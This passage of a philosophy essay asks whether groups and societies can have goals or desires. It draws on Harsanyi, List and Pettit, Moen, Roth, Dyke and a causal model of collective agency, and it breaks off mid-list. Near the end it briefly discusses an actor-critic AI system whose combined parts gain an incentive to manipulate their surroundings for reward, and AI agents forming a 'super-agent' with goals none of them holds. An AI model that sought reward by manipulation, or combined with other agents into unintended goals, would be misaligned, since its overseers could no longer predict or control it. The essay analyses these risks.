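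Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has three premises. Each person's evaluation of risky prospects obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. The evaluation made on behalf of society obeys them too. And if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for society, and better if it is also better for someone. It follows that the value of an outcome for society is a weighted sum of its utilities for individuals:

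$$W = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n$$

Here $u_1$ is the first person's utility, $w_1$ is the weight that it receives, and so on for all n people.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive the formula for two people sharing fruit. Suppose Bob also likes bananas best and coconuts least, and a strawberry has a utility of 0.8 for him. Set the social value at 1 if both get bananas and at 0 if both get coconuts. Suppose also that the value is 0.5 if one gets a banana and the other a coconut, whoever gets the banana. An apple for Ann is as good for her as a 60 percent chance of a banana, so an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann is worth 0.4.

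We can find the value to society of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry by comparing two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Each person has the same even chance of getting their fruit in both tosses, so the tosses must be equally good for society. The second is worth half of 0.3 plus half of 0.4, or 0.35. The first is worth half the value we want to find, so that value must be 0.7. This equals 0.5 × 0.6 plus 0.5 × 0.8, the weighted sum of their utilities.

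A sum of preferences can go against the majority. If 60 residents each gain one unit of utility from a bypass, 40 each lose two, and everyone has equal weight, the total is −20, so on this view the town prefers not to have the bypass.

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the formula ignores fairness. Suppose there is only one banana and it can't be divided. Under the formula, giving it to Ann, giving it to Bob, and tossing a coin for it are each worth 0.5. Diamond thought society should prefer the toss, because it gives both of them a chance. He therefore denied that one of the theory's axioms, independence (a different condition from Arrow's), applies to society. The axiom implies that a gamble between two equally good outcomes can't be better than either.

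*Social welfare functions and fairness* keeps the weighted sum by treating the procedure that distributes goods as part of what society evaluates. Losing a fair toss can then be better for Bob than being passed over. This seems to describe accurately what people care about, but it makes the theorem less informative, because one now has to know how people feel about every procedure as well as about who gets what.

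Harsanyi's theorem also leaves open how to compare one person's utility with another's. Ann's scale runs from 0 to 1 only by convention. Doubling all her numbers and halving her weight would leave the social ranking unchanged. So the theorem guarantees that weights exist but can't determine whether a banana matters as much to Ann as to Bob. In the town, the answer depends entirely on this comparison. The total is negative if the opponents' average loss is more than one and a half times the supporters' average gain, and positive if it is less.

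Amartya Sen showed that knowing how strong each person's preferences are doesn't avoid an impossibility like Arrow's unless those strengths can also be compared between people. Rough comparisons are often possible. Few people would doubt that losing a home is worse for one resident than five more minutes in traffic is for another. When the totals are close, though, the result depends on a judgement about how the preferences compare, and people who disagree about that judgement will disagree about what the town prefers.

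Sen also dismissed Harsanyi's result as a theorem about representing preferences, with little ethical content. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) respond in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* by assuming a utilitarian ranking that adds up people's utilities when no risk is involved. They prove that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then use a weighted version of that sum. Their proof links the theorem to utilitarian ethics for those who already accept that such sums are meaningful.

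### From a ranking to a desire

Even an agreed ranking might describe what would be best for a society, not what the society wants. Harsanyi's formula can guide a moral observer who wants to judge fairly between Ann and Bob, and the judgement then belongs to the observer. The economist Francis Bator made a similar point about the social welfare functions of his day when he wrote in 1957 that such a function "could be yours, mine, or Mossadegh's". (The last was probably the Iranian prime minister.)

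Even if everyone accepted one rule and it ranked the bypass first, the council could still be drafting objections to the road. A ranking is not yet a functional desire, because by itself it does not dispose anyone to act. A statistician in another country could compute it from survey data and never share it, without affecting anything in the town.

The ranking would begin to matter if a law required the council to hold a referendum and carry out the result. Officers would then buy land, appeal against a court ruling and look for a new contractor if the old one went bankrupt. But this disposition to act would depend on the law, the council and its officers, as well as on the residents' preferences. The council would also have to keep its decisions consistent, which majority votes on separate questions can't guarantee (the discursive dilemma). If the law lapsed, the residents could go on preferring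 the bypass by the same margin for decades without anyone building it.

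## The view that organised groups have desires of their own

If a town votes on questions one at a time and its council has to carry out every result, the council can receive contradictory instructions even though every voter is consistent. Christian List and Philip Pettit think that a group has to solve this problem before it can reliably pursue anything, and that a group that solves it has beliefs and desires of its own. They set out this view most fully in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. They agree with individualists that a group's attitudes are fixed by facts about its members, but they reject Quinton's view that those attitudes are merely a summary of the members' own.

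### What makes something an agent

Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes a simple robot whose only goal is to keep the glasses, cups and bottles on a table upright. When a bottle falls over, the robot's sensors register the bottle's size and position, and the robot rolls towards it, grips it and stands it up. Pettit thinks that having a goal, representing its surroundings and adjusting its actions to suit them is enough to make the robot a simple kind of agent, with something like a desire and beliefs. The robot can make mistakes, such as misjudging a glass in bad light or knocking it to the floor. A sunflower also moves reliably to face the sun, but Pettit doesn't count it as an agent, because it adjusts to little besides the angle of the light.

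People can act together without forming an agent of this kind. Suppose strangers on a beach link arms to reach a drowning child. They share an aim and a plan, and they succeed. But nothing about the group determines what it would have done if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff, so one can only guess what plan such helpful people would have made. A company or a club, by contrast, has procedures for making new plans when circumstances change, and those procedures keep working when new people take over.

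### Three judges and two premises

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed that courts with several judges can reach inconsistent results by majority vote. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for an injury. The law makes him liable only if his negligence caused the harm and he had a duty of care towards the injured person.

| | Negligence caused the harm | There was a duty of care | The defendant is liable |
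|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Judge B | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Judge C | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from the two premises. This happens because a different pair of judges accepts each premise, and only Judge C accepts both.

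Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. It can arise in any group whose decisions bear on one another, even if the group makes them months apart. Pettit imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. One member would pay for more defence by cutting other spending, another would cut defence to pay for other spending, and a third would raise taxes and spend more on both. If all three vote according to their views, the party promises more of everything with no new taxes, which it can't deliver without borrowing.

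List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, set out the four conditions in the version of the theorem that List and Pettit use in their book:

- Universal domain: the rule must work for every combination of judgements that members could have, as long as each member's own judgements are consistent and complete.
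- Collective rationality: the group's judgements must also be consistent, and must answer every question on the agenda.
- Anonymity: every member's judgements must have equal weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a statement must depend only on the members' judgements on that statement, and must depend on them in the same way for every statement.

No rule satisfies all four conditions if the group has at least two members and its questions are connected in the way the judges' questions are.

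The judges' votes show why. Two judges accept that negligence caused the harm, two accept that there was a duty of care, and two accept that the defendant is not liable. Under anonymity it makes no difference which two they are, so systematicity requires the court to treat the three statements alike. If the court accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it must accept their opposites, because it has to answer every question. It then contradicts itself again, by holding that negligence did not cause the harm and that there was no duty of care, but that the defendant is liable. The court can't set the case aside, because universal domain requires its rule to cover every combination of votes.

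A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. If its members can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of those who say no, majority voting is consistent, much as it is with single-peaked preferences. List and Pettit don't expect most groups to line up this way. A group could also leave some questions unanswered, as the UN Security Council often does, but it can't act on a matter while it has no view on it. Giving one member all the power would ensure consistency, but the group's attitudes would then be that member's. List and Pettit therefore recommend giving up systematicity.

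### How a group can adopt what its members reject

The court gives up systematicity if it uses a premise-based procedure, which Pettit calls premise-centred. The judges vote on negligence and on the duty of care, and the court applies the law to the results. It then finds the defendant liable, although two of its three judges think he isn't. If the judges voted only on liability, the defendant would win, but the court would not have settled which of the two premises it rejects.

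A premise-based procedure can even overrule everyone. Pettit imagines three workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that this is worth doing only if the danger is serious, the protection is effective and they can afford the loss. Each worker rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has the support of the other two workers, so if the chair takes votes on the premises, the company decides to give up the rise.

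When the chair announces the decision, none of the workers yet intends to carry it out. They form their intentions afterwards, because the company has decided. Pettit concludes that the company's intention can't be made up of the workers' intentions.

He also argues that groups with a purpose are under heavy pressure to behave like this company. People would ridicule a party that contradicted itself every few months or dropped an earlier promise whenever a new vote went against it. For its followers to take it seriously, the party has to let some past decisions limit later ones, even when most members would now prefer something else.

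The inference from consistency to a group mind relies on functionalism. A group that keeps its judgements consistent, revises them when evidence changes and acts on them functions like something with beliefs and desires, and Pettit sees no good reason to deny that it has them. Such a group has no perception or memory apart from its members', and he calls persons of this sort "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic". The group's attitudes can differ from every member's, so counting the group as well as its members does not count the same thing twice.

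A poll might find that voters want lower taxes, more defence spending and more spending on everything else. Each voter may be consistent, but the population, unlike an organised group, has no procedure for noticing or correcting the conflict. It would therefore be unfair to accuse the population of breaking its word, though it would be fair to accuse a party that published the same list as its programme.

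### From judgements to goals

The dilemma is about judgements, and it is less clear how much it shows about desires. In 2003 Pettit assumed that a group has a purpose, without explaining what makes that purpose shared. He extended the argument to intentions, as in the pay rise case, but allowed that such a group's desires are all-or-nothing. A person can want a quiet street a little or a lot, whereas on this account a council either intends to keep lorries out or doesn't.

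The argument does apply to goals that a group uses as premises. Suppose the council in the invented town has resolved to keep lorries off the High Street. A haulier then applies for a route through the centre, and most councillors would like to approve it because he employs forty people. If the council follows its resolution, it must object, and its officers will draft the objection. The council is then pursuing a goal against what most of its members now want in this case.

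Groups also have to rank their goals. If three factions on the council rank schools, roads and libraries as Condorcet's voters ranked A, B and C, majority voting on pairs produces a cycle. A premise-based procedure helps less here, because none of the three comparisons is a premise for the others. Any ranking the council adopts will go against a majority on at least one pair, so the council needs another device, such as a finance committee or a fixed order of voting. The officers can follow the resulting budget for a year, although no faction would have written it. This is close to Pettit's result for judgements, but it comes from Condorcet's problem and doesn't depend on List and Pettit's theorem.

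Consistency is also a weaker test for desires than for beliefs. Beliefs are consistent if they could all be true together. Alexander and Morley point out that desires can be irrational even if they could all be satisfied together, because pursuing one may get in the way of another. The council could want both a quiet High Street and a large lorry depot at the end of it. It is possible to have both, but every step towards the depot makes the street harder to keep quiet. A group could therefore pass Pettit's test for judgements and still have goals that work against each other.

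Real groups change which goals they put first. In 1995 the International Accounting Standards Committee, which wrote rules for company accounts, needed the backing of the international body of stock-exchange regulators, which demanded a set of core standards within three years. To save time, the committee copied much of an American standard on financial instruments almost word for word, and its board spent very little time on the technical content. According to Alexander and Morley, the members feared that the committee would lose its authority. They use the case to argue that one can explain such decisions through individuals. But the committee also did what one would expect of an agent that had two goals and had just learned that one was urgent.

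### Pettit's five elements, and states

In his 2023 essay Pettit lists five elements of group agency:

- Purposive flexibility: the group can pursue its goals across varied circumstances, as the robot does.
- Individual acquiescence: its members knowingly go along with what the group requires of them.
- An authorised voice: the members accept someone or something as speaking for the group.
- A constructed voice: unless a single person speaks for the group, the members have to build its voice from their own views and keep it consistent.
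- A capacity for commitment: the group can bind itself by what it announces.

Acquiescence distinguishes human groups from a hive of bees, whose members play their parts more or less mechanically. For Pettit, it need not be willing. A worker who takes a job to avoid starvation still acquiesces, because she knows that she is contributing to what the company does.

The idea of an authorised voice comes from Thomas Hobbes, who thought that a group could act as one by letting a spokesperson decide what it seeks and believes. If a club's members have agreed to follow their spokesperson, her announcement that the club wants a new hall makes this true, rather than reporting a desire the club already had. Hobbes thought a majority vote could play the same role, but he had not noticed the discursive dilemma.

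Pettit's simplest repair is a straw vote. The members vote on each question as it comes up and check the result against their earlier decisions. If there is a conflict, they discuss which decision to give up, possibly an earlier one. The votes don't determine the answer, so the members have to choose what the group will think. If nobody gives way, the group fails as an agent and may have to dissolve.

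A person who says she wants to move house and then stays put can claim that she misread her own feelings or that she has changed her mind. A group can't claim to have misread itself, because its announcement made the attitude its own. It can still say that it has changed its mind, unless it has pledged to do something. Pettit thinks that groups can pledge intentions but not desires, since whether a goal stays attractive depends on things outside their control. The council could pledge to keep lorries out for ten years, but not to go on finding the policy a good idea.

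Pettit counts the states that rule over societies as group agents, and a working state seems to have all five elements. Its ministries keep pursuing goals when their staff change, its courts deal with conflicts between laws, and its treaties bind later governments. Its membership is less clear. An unwilling conscript can acquiesce in Pettit's sense, but a baby can't. In 2003 Pettit also allowed that members silently endorse a group's decisions if they could leave or object but don't, though many citizens have little power to do either. A more defensible claim is that officials and active citizens make up the agent, which governs everyone else. "Norway wants to stay out of the European Union" could then be literally true of the Norwegian state without being true of Norwegian society.

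### Explaining the group through its members

Alexander and Morley doubt that the behaviour of any real group has to be explained at the level of the group. They drew on interviews with 21 people, most of whom had worked for the International Accounting Standards Board (the committee's successor) or the committee itself. Two men had hand-picked the board's first fourteen members, largely because they were like-minded. A forceful faction came to dominate the board's discussions, partly because its members were native English speakers and many of their opponents were not. Some board members wrote passages for the technical staff, who were supposed to draft proposals independently.

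The board therefore broke several of the theorem's conditions for ordinary human reasons. Its members also gave way on one standard to get what they wanted on another, which breaks systematicity. Alexander and Morley conclude that a group can give up systematicity and still be explained through its members. This seems right, and it counts against List and Pettit's claim that people have "little chance" of tracking a group agent by studying individuals. But a company that has to follow the board's rules needs to know what the board requires and is likely to require next, not who dominated which meeting. Treating the board as one agent may work well enough for that purpose.

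Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, goes further and argues that group agency is at most a useful fiction. He starts from the parsimony principle that people should not ascribe a mind to a group if they can explain its behaviour without one. List and Pettit accept this principle but think the dilemma justifies ascribing minds to groups, because different procedures turn the same individual judgements into different group judgements. Moen replies that members know how the procedure works and vote accordingly.

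Judges A and B, for example, both think the defendant is not liable. Under the premise-based procedure, if they care most about the verdict, either can get the court to find the defendant not liable by lying about the one premise he accepts. If each cares more about having the court accept that premise, both vote honestly and the court finds the defendant liable. If the court votes only on liability, caring more about the premise could lead them to vote for liability against their real opinion. The verdict depends on what the judges care about under either procedure. Whoever chooses the questions also influences it. Moen adds that with three or more possible outcomes, members or agenda-setters can manipulate practically any procedure that isn't a dictatorship.

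Strategic voting can also leave a group with beliefs that make no sense at the group level. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen imagines a party with three members, all of whom believe that greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them don't want the party to support cuts in emissions, so they vote against the claim about warming. The party then denies something that all its members believe and that the evidence plainly supports. The members' motives readily explain this denial, which is puzzling if we treat the party as an agent.

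List and Pettit propose designing groups so that honesty is in each member's interest. This is possible if the group decides each question separately and extra support for a statement never counts against it. But connected questions often can't be separated, so List and Pettit also hope that members can learn to care more about the group's reasons and less about winning, perhaps because others will think well of them. Moen objects that an account of real groups should not depend on such good behaviour. He does not think a straw vote would solve the problem either. In his example, the two members could have defeated the policy without lying, since both also reject the claim that the party should cut emissions if they cause warming. They would learn this from a straw vote, but might still lie in case somebody changed sides.

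Moen's example counts more against group beliefs than against group desires. A party that denies global warming has failed to track a fact, but opposing emissions cuts involves no such failure because a goal is not true or false. The party's position on cuts will guide its manifesto and its votes in parliament whether or not the members who produced that position were honest. Moen's argument about control does apply to desires. Pettit agrees with him that members remain ultimately in charge, but they disagree about whether the group can then have attitudes too. Moen's account explains well how a group adopts a position, but less well why the group keeps it after the people who voted for it have left, as the council did when it kept lorries out for thirty years.

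### Who acts when a group acts

Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, argues that the discursive dilemma alone can't establish that groups have minds. It shows at most that a group's attitudes can differ from its members'. Establishing group minds also requires a reason to think that the group's rationality is indispensable, and Roth considers two such reasons.

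One possible reason is that the best explanation of some social fact requires group minds. Pettit doesn't name a theory that provides such an explanation, and Roth thinks social science has too many individualist rivals for anyone to be confident that one will succeed. The other reason is practical, since people who want their group to achieve something find that they have to keep its decisions consistent. But this has to be a reason for somebody. If it is a reason for the group, the argument assumes what it was meant to prove, and if it is a reason for the members, they need a reason to act against their own judgement.

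Roth imagines three colleagues at a Chicago airport who, like Pettit's workers, each reject a different premise and end up on a train that none of them thinks they should take. If they board because each wants the group to stick to its reasoning, their behaviour makes sense. But then each has an intention that explains what the group does, which makes the group's mind less distinct from theirs. A defender of Pettit can answer that each colleague intends only to follow the decision, whatever it is, and that the premises and the procedure are still needed to explain why they took the train.

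Roth's other worry is about carrying out decisions. Someone who decides on Tuesday to go cycling on Saturday has normally settled the question. If she treats it as open again on Saturday morning, although nothing has changed, she probably never intended to go. Suppose a group decides to do something and Andre has to carry it out. Pettit holds that it is up to Andre whether to act for the group or for himself. Roth objects that the question is then still open, so the group hasn't formed an intention.

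It might help if someone else could step in when Andre refuses. Roth replies that someone has to find the replacement and give the instructions, which raises the same problem again. This is a serious difficulty for a few students who agree that somebody should complain to the head of department, because quite possibly nobody will. It matters less for an organisation with deputies, job descriptions and a payroll. If the officer responsible for the weight limit resigns, the council advertises the post. The decision still depends on people who could all refuse, but a functional desire only has to dispose its holder to act and adjust, not guarantee success. Groups can plausibly have intentions to different degrees, depending on how reliably someone will act on them.

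### Counting groups as agents because it works

Deborah Tollefsen bases group agency on interpretation. Like List and Pettit, she draws on Dennett's intentional stance. One can take this stance towards a chess computer by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, which predicts its next move far better than studying its circuits would. According to Moen, Tollefsen holds that organisations "really have beliefs" because interpreting them as agents reveals patterns that one would miss by looking only at individuals. List is more cautious and takes successful interpretation only as good evidence that a group is an agent.

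Tollefsen's approach applies to desires more directly than the dilemma does, because an organisation's beliefs alone aren't enough to predict what it will do. An observer who supposes that the council wants lorries off the High Street can expect it to object to the next haulier, whatever procedure it used to adopt the policy. Tollefsen also thinks that members who deliberate in an organisation should reason from its point of view rather than their own. Each member can then see that the group needs consistency to reach its goals, and so has a reason to accept a conclusion she personally rejects. Roth objects that Tollefsen doesn't explain why an individual should care about the group's goals. A salary or loyalty would often explain it, but both are facts about the individual.

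Moen's party is a harder case for her because her view depends on interpretation working. He argues that strategic voting makes interpretation fail so often that people do better to look at the members. He also points out that scholars of international relations regularly predict what countries will do by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, usually without thinking that countries really are agents. How often interpretation fails probably varies a great deal between groups. A foreign ministry that has followed the same published policy for decades is easy to predict as a single agent, but a coalition government whose ministers undermine each other in the press every week may make sense only to someone who knows what each minister wants.

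## The view that a whole society can have goals without being organised as one body

List and Pettit start from a group that combines its members' votes and has to keep the results consistent. Courts, councils and ministries are groups like this, but much of what people say about society concerns matters that no procedure settles. No assembly decided, for example, that dinner guests should smoke outside. Pogge ties a society's actions to a recognised procedure, and he shares other people's doubts about saying that society "approves of this and condemns that".

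Michelle Dyke (2023) argues in *Societies as group agents* that a loosely structured society can be an agent too. She defends the claims that societies can have goals and that they act to achieve them.

### Flattening the curve

Her example is the effort to "flatten the curve" during the Covid-19 pandemic, which meant slowing infections so that hospitals never had more patients at once than they could treat. Dyke thinks a society can pursue this goal even if some of the people who contribute to it don't share it. Someone who cares only about profit may help to slow the disease by selling protective equipment at a high price. We can imagine similar cases, such as a pensioner who stays in because she fears for her own health, an employer who closes his office to avoid being sued, and a student who wears a mask because the shop won't serve him without one.

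None of List's three kinds of collective attitude fits this case well. If these four people were asked what they were trying to achieve, none of them might mention hospitals, so the goal is neither a summary of their aims nor an aim they share. It isn't a corporate attitude of the usual sort either, because no organisation adopted it on their behalf. Dyke has to answer the objection that such a goal is redundant once we know everything about the members, but two other objections are more specific to loosely structured groups.

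### Who is in control

One can accept the story about the pandemic and still deny that the society did anything. A woman who decides to cross a room controls her own legs, but nothing in a society controls the pensioner and the mask seller in that way. They control themselves, and the society just ends up with fewer infections.

Dyke replies by drawing on functionalism, which holds that an agent controls its behaviour if its goals and its information about the world produce and adjust that behaviour, with no need for a commander inside the agent. The woman's nerve and muscle cells carry her across the room, though none of them is trying to reach the window. Since a person has no further power over her cells, it would be unfair to demand that a society have some further power over its members.

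If somebody puts a chair in the woman's way, she walks round it because she wants to be at the window. A defender of social agency still has to identify what makes a society adjust in this way. During the pandemic, the daily count of new cases may have helped by showing people how far they were from the aim, and the disapproval of shopkeepers and neighbours by putting pressure on anyone who ignored it. Without links of this kind, a society has no more control over the result than Hayek's walkers have over where their path forms. Even with them its control is loose, because a pensioner, unlike a muscle cell, can decide that she has had enough of staying in. The functionalist reply therefore works for some societies at some times, and the control it establishes comes in degrees.

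### Behaving as if

The other objection is that societies don't really act for ends, though it may be useful to speak as if they did, just as a plumber may find it helpful to think of water as trying to get downstairs. Dyke notes that this differs from Quinton's view that talk about a group is shorthand for talk about its members, because the objector need not think the members have the end either.

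A functionalist will ask how acting as if one had a goal differs from having one. An actor playing a starving man behaves as if he were hungry, but only while the script calls for it. He doesn't search his dressing room for food, and a large lunch doesn't change his performance. Real hunger would affect what he did in all these circumstances. Similarly, water flows as if it wanted to reach lower ground, but it stays behind a dam indefinitely even if a short climb would take it over the top. If some state of a society played the whole role of an end, and not just in some circumstances, a functionalist would say that the society had that end.

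This reply is reasonable but limited. It makes the objection depend on the facts about each society, and it doesn't show that any society escapes the objection. It also persuades only those who accept functionalism about goals. Carruthers, who thinks desire involves pleasure, could agree that a society had a goal in this sense and still deny that it desired anything.

### Sunflowers, flocks and bond markets

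Pettit thinks that something can have a genuine end without being an agent, as a sunflower has the purpose of facing the sun. The same might be true of a society. The bond market and a generation would presumably fail his conditions for agency, because neither has a procedure for making plans or a voice that its members accept as speaking for it.

Pettit is more willing to count groups of insects as agents. He thinks a hive of bees is one because it keeps itself going through changes in nesting sites, food and enemies, though no bee directs it. He also considers a flock in which each bird is disposed only to move towards any food it detects and to stay near its neighbours. Such a flock might forage flexibly in many environments. But Pettit assumes that human beings never form an agent in this way, because we treat whatever a person does for a group's purpose as an action she can answer for,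 rather than as a reflex.

The mask seller knows that masks slow infections, so his sales are not a reflex. But he doesn't acquiesce in Pettit's sense, because there is no organisation whose requirements he is going along with. It is less clear why that should matter. We can hold him responsible for his prices and still ask whether the sales, closures and evenings at home formed a pattern that would have adapted to obstacles. If bees can produce such a pattern without a spokesperson, we need evidence to conclude that people can't, and the fact that we hold each other responsible isn't evidence of that.

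The bond market causes more trouble for the other side. It reacts to news within minutes. A trader who notices that a bond is too cheap makes money by buying it, which corrects the price. If a government closes one exchange, much of the trade moves elsewhere. Yet few people would call the market an agent. Dyke uses the economy to illustrate how causes can operate at more than one level, but says she isn't relying on any claim that it has goals. So she needs some way to distinguish a society that flattens a curve from a market that moves a price. Perhaps the market has no particular result that it works to restore. If bad news doubles the interest rate on a country's debt, traders don't try to bring the old rate back. But one could answer that the market restores accurate prices, which makes it look rather like an agent.

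### A goal or a tendency

Three tests help to distinguish a goal from a tendency. Something with a goal finds another route when something blocks the usual one, changes what it does in response to evidence about whether the goal is being met, and drops methods that turn out not to work. Requiring adjustments that the members' motives can't explain would be too strict, since a society can act only through those motives. But if the adjustments continue after one set of motives has replaced another, that is evidence of a goal.

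The United States did well on the first test in the first year of the pandemic. When masks and hand sanitiser ran short in March 2020, people sewed masks at home and distilleries switched from spirits to sanitiser, some to help and others to keep a business open.

The United States had a mixed record of responding to evidence during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the spring of 2020, many people began staying at home before their state told them to. In November, however, millions flew to see their families for Thanksgiving, although cases were climbing and health officials had advised against travel. Fear in the spring and weariness by the autumn explain this behaviour more easily than a national goal does.

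Americans did worst at correcting errors. Households and shops kept scrubbing surfaces long after researchers had concluded that the virus spread mainly through the air. The most visible correction was the advice in April 2020 that the public should cover their faces after all, and it came from a federal agency, the kind of organised body List and Pettit have in mind.

At most, then, American society had a weak goal for some weeks, and organised bodies within it did much of the correcting. A sharper test is whether anyone would have replaced the mask seller. Many states restrict steep price rises during an emergency. Suppose such a law had driven him out of the trade while hospitals still lacked masks. If charities or new manufacturers had taken his place, the supply would not have depended on his greed, and there would be some reason to credit the aim to something larger than him. If nobody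 had replaced him, the flatter curve was probably a side effect of his search for profit.

### A formal criterion

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) offer a mathematical version of this kind of test in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a group as a collective agent when one can predict its behaviour by treating its members' joint actions as rational and goal-directed.

They begin with a single decision-maker. Each variable in their models, such as how much a factory emits, has a mechanism, which is the rule that sets its value. The mechanism for a decision is the decision-maker's policy. A utility function gives every outcome a score. A decision-maker is an agent with a given utility function if, however the other mechanisms are set, it adopts a policy that a rational agent with that utility function could adopt. In most of their examples, this means no other policy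 would have a higher expected score.

So far, even a stone would qualify as an agent, because it does as well as possible on a utility function that gives every outcome the same score. A *non-trivial* agent must also behave differently under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. A sunflower presumably fails this test. It turns as the light moves, but it follows one fixed rule and would keep turning to the sun even if the sun were made to harm it.

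To deal with groups, the modeller builds a second, coarser model in which one variable can stand for what several members do. She also needs a way to translate changes made to the members into changes in the coarse model. There are then two ways to predict the effect of a change. She can change the members, let them interact and describe the result in coarse terms. Or she can translate the change first and run only the coarse model. The coarse model is a valid abstraction if both ways give the same probabilities for every change she can translate, and also when she changes nothing. In simplified notation:

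$$P(\tau(V) \mid \text{change } y) = P(V^* \mid \text{change } \omega(y))$$

Here V stands for the members' variables and V* for the coarse ones. τ converts V into V*, and ω translates a change y to the members into a change to the coarse model. If the variable that stands for the group is an agent in a valid coarse model, we can model the group as one agent.

Their simplest example is a common machine learning design in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get a high prediction from the critic, and the critic tries to predict accurately, so neither is trying to get the reward. But if the critic predicts well, the actor chooses whatever brings the most reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a coarse model with a single reward-maximising agent is valid in their one-step version. This explains why the whole system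 has an incentive to manipulate its surroundings for reward, even though a standard analysis of the parts finds no such incentive in either. The pandemic society would similarly have a goal that neither the frightened pensioner nor the mask seller has.

### Countries as single agents

Their other example has five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen's utility is

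$$U = aq - bq^2 - dQ^2$$

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the total for all five. The number a measures how much the citizen gains from polluting, b how quickly those gains run out, and d how much the world's pollution bothers her. The coarse model ignores citizens and gives each country one formula of the same shape, with its own numbers A, B and D.

Suppose the model has only two countries, each with A equal to 12 and B and D both equal to 1. Each country then does best by choosing q = 6 − Q, so each pollutes 2 units and the total is 4. If a campaign in the first country lowers its A to 9, its best choice becomes q = 4.5 − Q, and the two countries settle at 1 and 2.5 units. The second country pollutes more than before, although none of its citizens wants anything different.

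Jørgensen and colleagues tested whether voting by individual citizens produces behaviour of this kind. They changed the citizens' preferences many times and trained a neural network to translate each change into new numbers for the countries. They compared the coarse model's predictions with the voting results and with a baseline in which the changes make no difference.

| Voting rule | Average error when countries are agents | Average error of the baseline |
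|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule charges voters for the losses their votes cause others, which gives them a reason to vote honestly and leads to the option with the highest total utility. Adding up the citizens' formulas gives another formula of the same shape, so the country behaves like an agent that wants to maximise Harsanyi's sum with equal weights. The median rule does almost as well. Under the random dictator rule, one citizen drawn by lot decides for everyone, and treating the country as an agent is worse than assuming that nothing changes. The citizens can be the same under all three rules, so how closely their country resembles an agent depends heavily on how it makes decisions.

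### What the criterion implies

The criterion doesn't require a constitution, a spokesperson or a shared aim. Jørgensen and colleagues mention markets of buyers and sellers, and even insects and the flowers they pollinate, as groups that people might intuitively treat as collective agents. The criterion could therefore count the bond market as a collective agent, which Pettit's conditions seem to rule out. But their experiment concerns countries that vote, so it doesn't show that a loosely structured society would meet the criterion.

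It also does not refute the as-if objection, which already allows for successful prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that agency may involve more than rational, goal-driven behaviour. Still, their standard is stricter than that of ordinary talk about what society wants, because the predictions must also hold after someone changes the members' preferences or circumstances.

They also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if each member has a fixed policy that it would keep however the other mechanisms changed. The proof assumes that every change in the coarse model corresponds to some change in the members, and that the coarse model keeps every distinction in the information the group acts on. Under these assumptions, a population whose members never revised their habits could not adapt as a whole to a new disease.

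The result matters for AI because researchers worry that many simple AI systems could combine into a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has. Components that never adapt offer some protection against this, but people want AI agents largely because they adapt. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, define a society of AI agents partly by this kind of adaptability. They consider trading programs that rigidly carry out preset strategies to be at most a society of the firms that run them.

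Lee and colleagues also require each member of a society to have an objective that it can pursue against the others. By this standard, a planner, an executor and a reviewer that exist only to write code together are a single unit, or "hive-mind", rather than a society. Dyke's position implies that a population can be both a society and an agent. The two views are compatible if members with conflicting aims can still produce a single goal together, as the simulated countries suggest.

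Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which populations of AI agents developed strong collective biases although the individual agents had none, and they warn that making each agent safe doesn't guarantee a safe population. A shared bias isn't necessarily a goal, since it may be only a convention, like driving on the right. To test whether it is a goal, researchers could disturb the bias and see whether the agents restored it in another way, and whether they dropped it once it stopped benefiting them. Researchers can rerun a population of AI agents from the same starting point with one thing changed, but they can't do this with a real society such as the United States in 2020.

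## Whether a society could feel anything

A society, like a chess computer, could pursue a goal without feeling anything. Most philosophers who think groups have goals deny that groups have the phenomenal consciousness that felt desires require. Georg Theiner, for instance, accepts that groups can have cognition, but asks whether a group could have the collective equivalent of a headache.

In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) separates experience from awareness. A group is aware of something if it holds the information and can use and report it, as the FBI may be aware of a fact in an investigation. List says his university has a kind of sleep during the vacation, when its offices close and its email servers send automatic replies, but a scandal in the press would wake it up. He thinks organised groups literally have awareness, because awareness depends on how a system functions.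 This leaves open whether the university experiences anything.

### From rabbits to the United States

The most elaborate case for group experience comes from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*. Materialism, as he uses the word, is the view that people have experiences because the matter they are made of is organised in the right way, with no need for an immaterial soul. His argument has roughly six steps:

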